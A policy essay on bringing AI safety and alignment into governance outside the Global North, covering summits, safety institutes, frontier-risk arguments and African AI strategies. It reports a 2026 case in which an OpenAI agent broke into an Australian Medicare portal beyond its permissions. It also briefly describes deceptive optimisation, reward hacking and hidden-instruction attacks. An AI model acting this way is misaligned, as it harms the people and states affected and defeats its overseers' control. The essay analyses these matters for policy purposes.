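# Bringing AI safety and alignment into regional policy outside the Global North

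## What AI safety and alignment mean, and how they became a matter for governments

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing unintended harm or being misused. Alignment, one part of that work, is the technical problem of making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Both terms developed in research communities in the United States and Britain, and until about 2023 few people outside those communities had reason to use them. Governments have since taken them up. Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted summits on AI, and nine countries and the European Union belong to a joint network for testing advanced systems. Officials in Southeast Asia, India, Africa and Latin America now have to work out what an agenda from elsewhere should mean for them.

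### One chatbot, four kinds of check

Suppose Cambodia's health ministry offers a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy in Khmer. It runs on an American company's large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to write replies. Regulators are preparing for cases like this. In September 2025, HealthAI, an agency that runs a network of health regulators on the safe use of AI, announced that India had joined the network (HealthAI, 2025).

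Checking the chatbot's alignment means asking whether training produced the behaviour the ministry intended. If the developer trained the model on users' ratings, and users give high ratings to comforting answers, the chatbot could comfort a woman whose symptoms call for a hospital instead of sending her there. The developer would have caused this by rewarding the wrong thing, without any malfunction or attack. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a paper by researchers and practitioners from Africa, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) mention this kind of mis-specified goal along with a more worrying failure, "deceptive optimisation", in which a system appears to serve the intended goal while serving another.

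AI security deals with attackers who might steal the women's records, corrupt the data, or slip the model hidden instructions that change its advice.

A safety check covers the alignment question as well as harms that have little to do with goals. For example, the chatbot may give a wrong dose. Its Khmer may be much worse than its English, because Khmer is a low-resource language, meaning there is little digital text for training and testing. Nurses may also come to trust the chatbot and stop checking its answers.

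Responsible AI, or trustworthy AI, refers to concerns about rights and accountability, such as whether the women agreed to the use of their questions as data, whether poor rural users get worse advice than users in Phnom Penh, and who is accountable for a death.

These checks overlap, and researchers disagree about their boundaries. In *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) call AI safety "a nebulous concept" and include fairness, transparency and accountability in it, though they acknowledge that responsible AI covers much of the same ground. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple rule, that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They find the rule appealing but at odds with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. In a footnote,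 Segun and colleagues extend AI safety to any unintended harm from AI systems, but their main text limits it to the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

Chua and colleagues count building multilingual language models as an AI safety initiative, on the grounds that it promotes equity and inclusion, but a researcher working on deceptive optimisation probably would not. Tallies of countries "active on AI safety" therefore depend on the definition used, and can differ a great deal even when compiled in good faith.

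### Catastrophic and societal risk

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between catastrophic and societal risks. Chua and colleagues define catastrophic risks as low in probability and high in impact, with human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation as examples. Societal risks are more ordinary, such as lost jobs, disinformation and tension between communities. Impact is a useful part of this definition, but probability is less so, because people disagree about how likely catastrophe is and a definition shouldn't settle that question. Sorting risks by the size and reversibility of the harm is cleaner and leaves their likelihood open.

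The chatbot poses societal risks, such as bad advice and leaked records. The underlying model may pose a catastrophic risk if it can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies could not rule this out when they tested new models in 2025. The Cambodian ministry can do a fair amount about the chatbot's advice but has very little influence over what the underlying model can do.

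"Societal" risks can still be severe. Segun and colleagues point to Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where manipulation of public opinion led people to refuse treatment and attack health workers, and they argue that AI makes such manipulation cheaper. What counts as "frontier" also changes over time. Chua and colleagues note that GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that many people first encountered in 2022, might have counted as frontier AI then but was commonplace three years later.

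### Global South, Global Majority, and the countries that fit neither

"Global South" and "Global Majority" are overlapping names for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania outside the richest group. "Global Majority" highlights that most of the world's people live there. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses the term for countries in those regions that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as minorities.

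Neither name sorts countries well where AI is concerned. Singapore is rich, and in the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores countries' commitments with a focus on human rights, it came 11th in the world, while Laos and Myanmar fell in the bottom 15 percent. AI Safety Asia, the non-profit behind the report by Chua and colleagues, has logged at least 45 AI policy documents for Singapore since 2020, against 23 for the Philippines and 12 for Malaysia. (The count includes regional documents and some that have nothing to do with safety, so it gives only a rough idea of the gap.)

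China fits even less well. Okolo and Raji describe computing power, data and expertise as concentrated in the West "with China as a notable exception". They cite figures that put China's share of the world's AI patents at 69.7 percent and the United States' share at 14.2 percent.

The Gulf states are wealthy and buy or build advanced AI, yet Okolo and Raji include Saudi Arabia in a list of Global Majority countries. Segun and colleagues, writing about outside influence on Africa, discuss the cloud business of China's Huawei and Alibaba alongside Microsoft's partnership with G42, an Abu Dhabi company. For an African regulator, these are all foreign suppliers, whether they come from the North or the South. Readers learn very little from a claim that "three countries of the Global South took part" if the three are Singapore, China and the United Arab Emirates, so it is usually better to name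 them.

### A research community in two countries

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* dates the worry that machines will escape human control to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that more capable machines brought "the catastrophe" of their dominance nearer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the modern field of AI safety to later work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people across many intellectual tasks) as a threat to human existence.

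In 2016 a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophical worry into an engineering agenda with five items:

- negative side effects, the damage a system does on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure of success without doing the job;
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when people cannot check every output;
- safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial without dangerous trials;
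- robustness to distributional shift, meaning reliability on inputs unlike the training data.

The Khmer chatbot would face distributional shift every day. Failure in low-resource languages was always within the scope of the technical agenda, at least on paper, but that does not mean anyone tested for it.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the people behind the agenda by analysing web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its foundational ideas came from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources), longtermism (the view that the far future carries great moral weight) and the study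 of existential risk. The paper illustrates how the community recruits with a composite example, in which a computer science student at an American university joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends her evenings reading papers from the forums on how to make such models safer.

Money mattered too. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed large sums to these causes. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt, but the community survived, and its members had already spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues report that policy-makers "on both sides of the Atlantic" turned to it for solutions. They studied how the community forms and sustains itself, so their work is better evidence of where the ideas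 came from than of why ministers adopted them.

Critics have objected that the AI safety community is too close-knit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 proposal for a code of research conduct, cites Ahmed and colleagues on the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation and on the outsized influence a fairly small group has had over policy. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reviews the complaint that the field excluded outsiders and neglected AI's wider effects on society, and adds that safety research has since broadened, for instance into the technical side of governance. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the objection to frontier safety frameworks, which set out how AI companies will manage severe risks, because companies design them internally without consulting the communities they affect. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published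 or updated such frameworks in 2025. The criticism about consultation seems fair, but a lack of consultation does not mean that the companies are worried about the wrong risks.

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The research concern became a matter for governments in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments there signed the Bletchley Declaration, which listed misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity among the particular safety risks that arise at the frontier of AI. The declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Governments were therefore considering both senses of safety from the start, though the summit's follow-up work focused more on frontier risks.

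Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. Segun and colleagues also count a 2024 meeting in Kenya, which Britain's AI minister omits from the sequence in his foreword to the second International AI Safety Report. Countries outside the Global North took part, including Indonesia, whose delegate at Bletchley, Hammam Riza, later contributed to the report by Chua and colleagues. But Britain, South Korea and France convened the summits, and Okolo and Raji see "a glaring absence of Global Majority leadership" in these meetings. In Delhi in 2026, India widened the subject to development and inclusion. *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability*, an assessment by the consultancy The Asia Group, reports 89 endorsements of the Delhi declaration, compared with 60 for the Paris one.

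Attending a summit is a weak form of participation. The bodies that came out of the summits better show who was given work to do.

### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders at Bletchley asked for a shared base of evidence on general-purpose AI, and the International AI Safety Report is the result. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It aims to help governments with what the report calls the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations.

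More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The list for the second edition includes Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia and the Philippines from outside the Global North, along with China, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are harder to classify. The United States is not on the list. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the content. Nearly all the writers work at institutions in North America or Europe, with Concordia AI in Beijing the clear exception. Other people and groups from the South could comment on the draft but did not write it, either as senior advisers, such as Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, or as reviewers, such as the African Centre for Technology Studies.

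The report's scope has also narrowed. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. For 2026 the team limited the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel, but kept effects on jobs and human autonomy. The change matters for readers such as Segun and colleagues, who organised their survey of African risks around the 2025 categories and treat environmental harm as one of the continent's main risks. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition that ties safety in the Global South to inclusion, institutional readiness and fair access to computing power.

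### The safety institutes and their network

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Segun and colleagues report that the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set one up after the Bletchley summit. Singapore is the only one outside the Global North, and of the countries counted in the Global South, it has the weakest claim to belong there.

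In November 2024 governments joined such bodies into the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a July notice from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the same ten, so membership has not grown since the start. India, China and Indonesia are not members, and neither is any country in Latin America. Kenya is the only African member, and it seems to have joined without an institute of its own, since Segun and colleagues found in 2025 that no African country had one.

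In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice in testing. Singapore's institute wrote one of three accompanying papers, on how to test a whole AI system, such as a chatbot in use, rather than the model inside it. The Canadian and French institutes wrote the other two. Singapore's topic is probably the most useful of the three for a health ministry that has bought someone else's model.

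The word "safety" has been disappearing from the institutions' names. Britain's institute now has "security" in its title. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and it still evaluates advanced models for safety as well as capability.

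The network changed its name too, and since December 2025 it has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government attributed the change to the network's "evolving priorities" in its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US centre, said more bluntly that the centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement.

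## The case for and against putting frontier risk on these agendas

The argument for putting frontier risk on the agenda of governments that build no frontier AI runs as follows:

1. Harm from frontier AI crosses borders.
2. States without frontier laboratories still have levers over the technology: what they buy, which data centres they host, how they vote in international bodies, and the specialists they train.
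3. Companies and a few governments are fixing the rules now, and the rules will be hard to change later.
4. So these states should act now.

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest case for putting frontier risk on these agendas. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the paper. Cecil Abungu, one of its two lead authors, coordinates the ILINA Program, which runs seminars and fellowships for AI safety researchers in Africa. The paper covers the harm and the urgency at length but says less about the levers. An earlier paper by Abungu and two other co-authors is a better source on those.

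The conclusion also needs a fourth premise, that work on frontier risk would do more good than the work it displaces. A busy official may accept the first three and still question this one, and most of the objections are to it.

### Six routes to harm

Abungu and colleagues use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable work at or above human level, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six ways such systems could hurt the Global South, which they define to exclude China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore.

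- Companies in rich countries send IT support and telemarketing abroad because labour there is cheap. If AI does the work for less, they will bring it home, and poorer countries will lose the advantage on which they built their exports.
- Armed groups could get autonomous weapons from foreign patrons, much as outside powers have reportedly supplied drones to the sides in Sudan's war.
- Governments could leave surveillance agents running indefinitely, in countries where courts and data protection laws are weak.
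- Systems that know their users well could manipulate them. The authors cite surveys in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did.
- Models that learn from mostly Western text and Western ratings could entrench Western norms.
- A misaligned system could pursue goals that end in mass death, possibly extinction.

Only the last of these requires anyone to lose control of a system. The other five are mostly societal risks of a kind ministries already know, and more capable systems would increase them. A reader who finds extinction far-fetched can therefore accept most of the case. But the evidence for those five comes largely from today's AI, and applying it to more capable systems is an extrapolation. For instance, a survey that finds Brazilians trust AI does not show that anyone has used AI to manipulate them.

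The paper argues that defence at home is unlikely to achieve much. Users can get round a national block with a virtual private network, and a government that wanted to slow a model down would have to find the right data centres, which may well be abroad. Its authors also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. The paper therefore recommends that these countries try to influence AI development while it is under way, through expert study groups, national and regional policies that single out highly capable AI, and coalitions that press companies and Western governments. But a state that can do little at home has to rely more on persuading people abroad, and small states are usually weakest there.

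### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

A 2026 incident offers a test of the claim that harm crosses borders. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States, and the date the prime minister gave for the breach), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

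OpenAI later told the agency that runs Medicare that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed files, and written a small test file to the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Still, this was misalignment in the plain sense that the agent pursued a legitimate task by means its developer did not intend.

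The delay in reporting the breach is more troubling than the data involved. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and it used an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email.

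So a frontier company's system did reach into a state that had neither bought nor approved it, which supports the premise for small harms. Extending the premise to catastrophic harm requires a further argument about what more capable systems could do, beyond the evidence of a break-in at one ageing portal. Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", which suggests that ordinary website security would have been a better defence than any policy on frontier risk.

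Australia also belongs to the Global North, and its response reflects that. It had a signals intelligence agency to help investigate and an AI safety institute to inform, and Kwon flew in from the United States to answer questions. In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties and said companies would have to report breaches, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies do not have that duty yet. The government has accepted recommendations for officials to consider reporting rules, but these set no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

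Until some government legislates, AI companies can decide whether to tell victims about an incident, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with misaligned agents, but it is unclear from that figure whether any are in Southeast Asia, India, Africa or Latin America. A poorer state could easily have an older portal and a less closely monitored inbox than Australia, and its parliament may not be able to get an OpenAI executive to appear before it.

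### What a state without a laboratory can do

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) challenge the assumption that countries outside the United States, China and Europe can play only a marginal role in governing catastrophic risk. They assume AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe and ask where these countries might matter.

One answer is data centres, because Indian law becomes important if a company trains a dangerous model in India. The paper notes that India's AIRAWAT supercomputer ranked 75th in the world in 2023 and that Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity there. Its evidence for Africa is thinner. It cites an estimate that a data centre needs at least 10 megawatts to host an AI supercomputer, and a 10-megawatt solar farm that serves Amazon's site in South Africa. But a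 solar farm's peak output is not the capacity of the data centre it feeds, and the 10-megawatt threshold, which dates from 2023, is too low for frontier training runs today. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* puts Africa's share of global data-centre capacity below 1 percent, though the continent has 18 percent of the world's people, and adds that most of South Asia, Southeast Asia and Latin America depend on infrastructure elsewhere.

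Abungu, Malonza and Adan expect more data centres to come to the Global South partly because governments there are desperate for investment and will offer land and tax breaks. A government in that position will find it hard to bargain for safety conditions.

Labour is another source of influence. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If much of that rating is done in one country, its government has some influence over a step in alignment. According to the paper, this depends on the method staying important and on the country staying attractive as a place to do the work. The influence is probably weak, because companies can move the work elsewhere or have another AI system do the rating.

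When a developer publishes a powerful open model, people anywhere can train it further and may make it more dangerous, and only their own government can easily stop them. This gives that government a responsibility but little bargaining power.

Abungu, Malonza and Adan draw on precedent to consider how poorer countries might use their votes in international bodies. These countries helped to shape the rules on climate and intellectual property, partly through the narratives they adopted, such as the claim that public health matters more than patents. The climate example suggests that their influence may not favour safety, because the narrative there was that a low-carbon transition would hold back growth. If these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development, they might use their votes to loosen the rules on it.

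AI specialists are leaving the Global South. The Wilson Center's *The Rise of AI in the Global South* describes how Britain, Canada, France and Australia are changing their immigration rules to attract them, so countries in the Global South must compete for their own graduates.

The remaining option is procurement. Okolo (2025) notes in *A new writing series* that governments across Africa, Asia and Latin America increasingly buy AI that companies developed mainly in Western contexts. Abungu and colleagues (2024) leave procurement off their list of actions, which is odd because a ministry can set conditions in a contract without anyone else's consent. However, a small buyer may not get all the conditions it asks for, and contract conditions don't cover systems that came in without a contract, such as the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

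A sceptic can also argue that only the few countries that produce frontier AI need to coordinate. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* acknowledges this argument but replies that as capabilities spread, any global regime will come to depend on countries everywhere, so including them early avoids failures later. That is a persuasive reason for rich countries to invite poorer ones. It gives poor countries less reason to join early, because they might get better terms by holding out until a regime needs their cooperation.

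Countries also differ greatly in how much influence they have. India has computing power, a large market and diplomatic weight, and Brazil and Singapore have some of each. For Laos or Malawi, the realistic way to gain influence is to join a coalition led by others.

### Are the rules being fixed now?

Iluobe and Selvan (2026) make the case for urgency in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, an essay based on African governments' speeches and national strategies. They argue that a country will find its infrastructure investments and governance arrangements hard to reverse once they are in place. They also warn of "governance dependency", in which rules written elsewhere shape African AI systems without reflecting African priorities. A 2024 policy paper for T20 Brasil, the think-tank forum attached to Brazil's G20 presidency, describes how this can happen: developing countries tend to adopt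 regulatory frameworks from rich countries, above all from the European Union.

The agenda has changed more since Bletchley than this suggests. The network of safety institutes has changed its priorities, and the International AI Safety Report has narrowed its scope. A ministry that had mastered the agenda of November 2023 would have had to learn much of it again by 2026. Acting quickly makes more sense for commitments that last, such as a 20-year data-centre agreement or a technical standard that suppliers build into their products, than for summit declarations.

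### Is safety a luxury?

Economists call something a luxury good if people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer. If AI safety is a luxury good, a government short of nurses and electricity will sensibly leave uncertain or distant risks until later. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said that Africa should not even be talking about AI while it lacks common access to electricity. They think the luxury argument has some merit, but they make two replies to it.

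Their first reply is that the most important risks are already here. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are happening now, and dependence on foreign technology is growing. This is true, but it supports the case for addressing frontier risk less than it seems to. They separate "proximate" safety, which covers disinformation, bias and cybercrime, from "structural" safety, which covers concentrated power, weakened oversight and misaligned systems. Most of the harms in the reply are proximate, so a ministry could accept it in full and spend all its money on fighting scams. Only the points about dependence and lock-in support work on structural safety.

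The second reply is that politics helps create the trade-off between safety and opportunity. Officials often speak very optimistically about AI, and large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritise. So the neglect of safety may partly reflect lobbying and incentives that favour adoption. This is a good reason to distrust the consensus, but it does not show that it is wrong, since companies sometimes lobby for positions that are correct, and the ministry still has to choose how its staff spend their time.

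Abungu and colleagues may offer a better answer. They argue that weak institutions and dependence on cheap labour make the same shock more damaging in a poor country than in a rich one. A poor country therefore has more need of protection, even though it finds it harder to afford, just as a household without savings needs insurance more than a wealthy one does. Whether the protection is worth funding depends on how much it costs and whether it would work, which depends on how strong the country's policy levers are.

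A related objection is that caution delays growth. If AI can help a country skip stages of development, as mobile phones did, then each month of testing delays better clinics and larger harvests. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* replies that the choice between safety and innovation is a false one, and that successive summits have reinforced it. The Bletchley summit focused on safety, the Paris summit celebrated investment and treated regulation as a possible obstacle, and a 2025 summit in Kigali stressed development and gave less attention to systemic risk. *AI and the Global South* (2026), a paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, similarly recommends flexible rules that build safeguards while promoting innovation.

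Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off "largely artificial", which seems about right. A hospital that buys an unreliable system and has to withdraw it has gained no time by skipping the tests. But if a good system waits three months for approval, patients go without it during that time. Another common argument is that safety builds the public trust on which adoption depends. This argument is weaker in countries where people already trust AI, and surveys that Abungu and colleagues cite suggest they do in Brazil, India and South Africa. The greater worry there is that people will adopt bad systems too readily.

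### Who sets the agenda

Many critics object that the concern about frontier risk comes from outside these regions. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, attributes 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models to the United States, Western Europe or China. The countries that make the models also convene most of the meetings about their risks. On this view, a ministry in Accra that sets up a frontier-risk team has adopted other countries' concerns.

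Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that countries outside the network of safety institutes give up the chance to shape the agenda. They also miss the chance to test foreign systems, which may be safe where their makers deploy them but unsafe elsewhere. But taking part does not guarantee influence, and it can lend legitimacy to decisions others have already made.

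The field has also overlooked the Global South more than it has pressed frontier risk on it, contrary to what the objection implies. In 2023 Abungu, Malonza and Adan noted that Open Philanthropy, then by far the largest funder in the area, was recruiting for AI policy posts with a stated preference for expertise in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China. African researchers have since taken up the subject on their own initiative. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) describes how one of them, Darlington Akogo, prompted a system called Moremi Bio Agent to design toxic substances without safety guardrails, though designing a toxin on a computer is much less than making one. Critics could point out that Abungu and Iradukunda have ties to Cambridge and Harvard and belong to the community whose ideas they are bringing home, which is true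 but has no bearing on whether their argument is sound.

Okolo goes further. In February 2025 she opened a series of commentaries at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on the premise that Global Majority countries should change the agenda rather than join it. She argues that the dominant idea of AI safety rests on Western assumptions about knowledge, serves institutions in high-income countries, and favours "abstract future scenarios" over harms that marginalised communities, including those in rich countries, already suffer. At the project's launch webinar, hosted by Brookings (2025), she said the result was AI systems that perform poorly in diverse environments and reinforce bias.

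Much of her evidence is about how AI models are tested. Widely used benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) draw on American law, politics and culture, and developers have treated the American bar exam as a measure of capability. She proposes adding tests such as the West African school-leaving certificate, Brazil's national secondary-school exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam. She also recommends money and computing power for researchers in these regions, research into how AI works within local social structures, new safety frameworks that draw on more than one tradition of knowledge, and forums that are more open than the summits.

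The pieces in the series differ in how much they would change the existing agenda. In *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, Kraprayoon (2025) calls for public engagement in policy and stronger local research, which would fit within the current field. Ben Kereopa-Yorke's piece on Oceania, which Okolo announced, would change the field much more. Kereopa-Yorke rejects its emphasis on growth and control and starts from environmental justice and Indigenous sovereignty over data. A safety institute that tests models for dangerous capabilities would do almost nothing to advance these aims.

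The criticism makes two separate claims, one about measurement and one about priorities. If safety tests work badly outside English and outside rich countries, they also work badly for catastrophic risks, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language. Anyone who worries about frontier risk should want that fixed. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that safety proposals tend to assume working courts and data protection authorities, and that safeguards relying on these institutions may fail where they are weak.

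The claim about priorities is harder to assess. Okolo says that discussion has focused disproportionately on speculative existential risks while minimising present harms. This fairly describes some forums, but it does not establish that attention to existential risks reduced attention to present harms. The word "speculative" also fits less well after the summer of 2026, when agents acted in ways their developers did not intend, though only on a small scale.

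Like Okolo, Abungu and colleagues describe models that carry Western norms into other cultures, and they doubt that retraining on local data would change the models' foundations. They therefore conclude that concern about AI in general "will not suffice" and that governments must attend to highly capable systems in particular. Okolo wants attention to shift to the systems people use now. The disagreement is about how much worse the harms will become as capability grows, and whether anyone outside a few companies can affect that growth.

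### Five staff-months

Even a government that accepts the case for working on frontier risk needs people to do the work. Abungu and colleagues concede that AI expertise and money are scarce in these countries while "other priorities are endless". Yet they ask for study groups on highly capable AI rather than AI in general, and these are more likely to take staff away from work on present harms. Rich countries could fund the work. Encode Justice (2025), a youth advocacy group, wants the Global North to support safety institutes in the Global South, with a feasibility study within six months and plans for implementation within two years. That support would ease the staffing problem, but it would also strengthen the complaint about outsiders.

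Suppose a digital ministry has 20 staff-months a year for AI work and has committed 15 of them to scams and data protection. It can use the other five for either a frontier-risk unit or incident reporting and procurement tests.

Five staff-months is less than half of one post, so the "unit" would be one part-time official. That person could read the International AI Safety Report, brief the minister, attend a summit and join a coalition's calls, but could not test a frontier model in any depth and might struggle to get access to one.

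Under the alternative, the ministry spends two staff-months on reporting and three on tests. Checking a security inbox for 20 minutes each working day takes about 80 hours a year, or half a staff-month. Staff use the other month and a half to prepare a reporting form, a list of whom to alert, and security contacts at the main AI companies. If the ministry buys six AI systems a year, it can spend half a staff-month testing each one. Staff would check whether the system is accurate in local languages, whether it will write a convincing scam message, and whether hidden instructions in a document can make it leak records or exceed its permissions. Each contract would require the supplier to report incidents within three days.

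| Event | Frontier-risk unit | Reporting and procurement tests |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company's agent breaks into a ministry portal | The official may know whom to call | Staff see a warning within a working day and pass it on, but do not prevent the breach |
| A chatbot on offer to the ministry writes scams in the local language | No effect | Tests may catch it before purchase |
| Talks begin on a treaty about frontier AI | The ministry sends someone who knows the subject | The ministry has a record of local incidents but no specialist |
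| A foreign laboratory loses control of a powerful model | Very little effect | Very little effect |

The tests and the reporting desk help the 15-month team immediately and give the ministry some early warning of systems that exceed their permissions. They only partly serve the frontier aim, because the ministry would learn little from either about biological weapons or about models it never buys.

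The unit is the better choice only if (*p* − *q*) × *V* is greater than *b*. Here *p* and *q* are the chances that the unit and the alternative, respectively, avert a catastrophe, *V* is the value of averting one, and *b* is the value of the present harm that reporting and tests prevent beyond what the unit would prevent. Someone who thinks *V* is enormous can favour the unit even if *p* is only slightly greater than *q*. But nobody can measure that difference for one part-time official, and it could be negative, since a country with good incident records may contribute more to international rules than one with a well-informed delegate. *b* is modest by comparison, but the ministry can check it within a year.

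For most small ministries, reporting and tests look like the better use of the five months. That could change for a government that hosts very large data centres or expects to have influence in treaty talks, because its *p* is higher. It could also change if governments pooled their time. Twelve ministries that each gave one staff-month a year could together support a full-time specialist on frontier risk, and the invented ministry would have a month and a half to spare from the second year, once its reporting system was in place.

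## What national strategies and official speeches say

Most of the evidence on what governments prioritize comes from their published texts, mainly national AI strategies and speeches about AI, because few ministries publish how they divide their staff's time. These texts are easy to collect and compare. They show which priorities a government wants to be known for, but are weaker evidence of what its officials do.

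### Thirteen strategies and 35 speeches

Iluobe and Selvan, who weighed the luxury argument, collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also collected African countries' national AI strategies and policy frameworks, along with the African Union's continental strategy. Their introduction counts twelve countries with strategies, but their methods section and results table both list thirteen, so this report uses thirteen.

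They considered sorting the documents with software and decided that the collection was too small and too mixed. Instead they read each document in full and graded it by hand. For strategies they judged four things:

- tone, which could be enthusiastic, cautious, or "instrumental" (AI as a development tool that needs managing);
- how far the document presents AI as a driver of development;
- how prominent safety and risk are;
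- framework depth, meaning whether the document sets out specific institutions, monitoring and means of enforcement.

All thirteen strategies scored High on development. Nigeria, for example, ties AI to its goal of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. On safety, two strategies scored High, four Medium-High, one Medium and six Low.

Every strategy scored High on development, so these grades can't be used to test whether an emphasis on development crowds out safety. Nigeria and Morocco also scored High on safety, so one document can at least include both priorities. But promises are easy to make on paper, and any trade-off would show up in budgets and staffing. On depth, every strategy except Mauritania's scored "Substantive", including five of the six that scored Low on safety, so a strategy can evidently be specific about institutions without being specific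 about safety.

Five of the six Low scores went to countries whose governments work mainly in French or Arabic (Zambia is the exception), although Morocco scored High. Iluobe and Selvan do not discuss this pattern. The vocabulary of AI safety developed in English and may reach English-speaking ministries sooner, or the language of the documents may have affected the grading. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge leaving out some speeches because of language and translation, but they do not explain how they handled strategies in French or Arabic.

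### Ethiopia on paper and at the podium

Iluobe and Selvan used three labels for speeches and statements. "Development Champions" talk mainly about growth, "Governance Advocates" give more weight to ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine strong ambitions for development with real engagement on risk. Nine countries appear in both sets of documents, so their scores can be compared.

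| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches | Label for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Morocco | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Ethiopia | Medium-High | Low | Development Champion |
| Ghana | Medium-High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-High | Medium-High | Governance Advocate |
| Rwanda | Medium-High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
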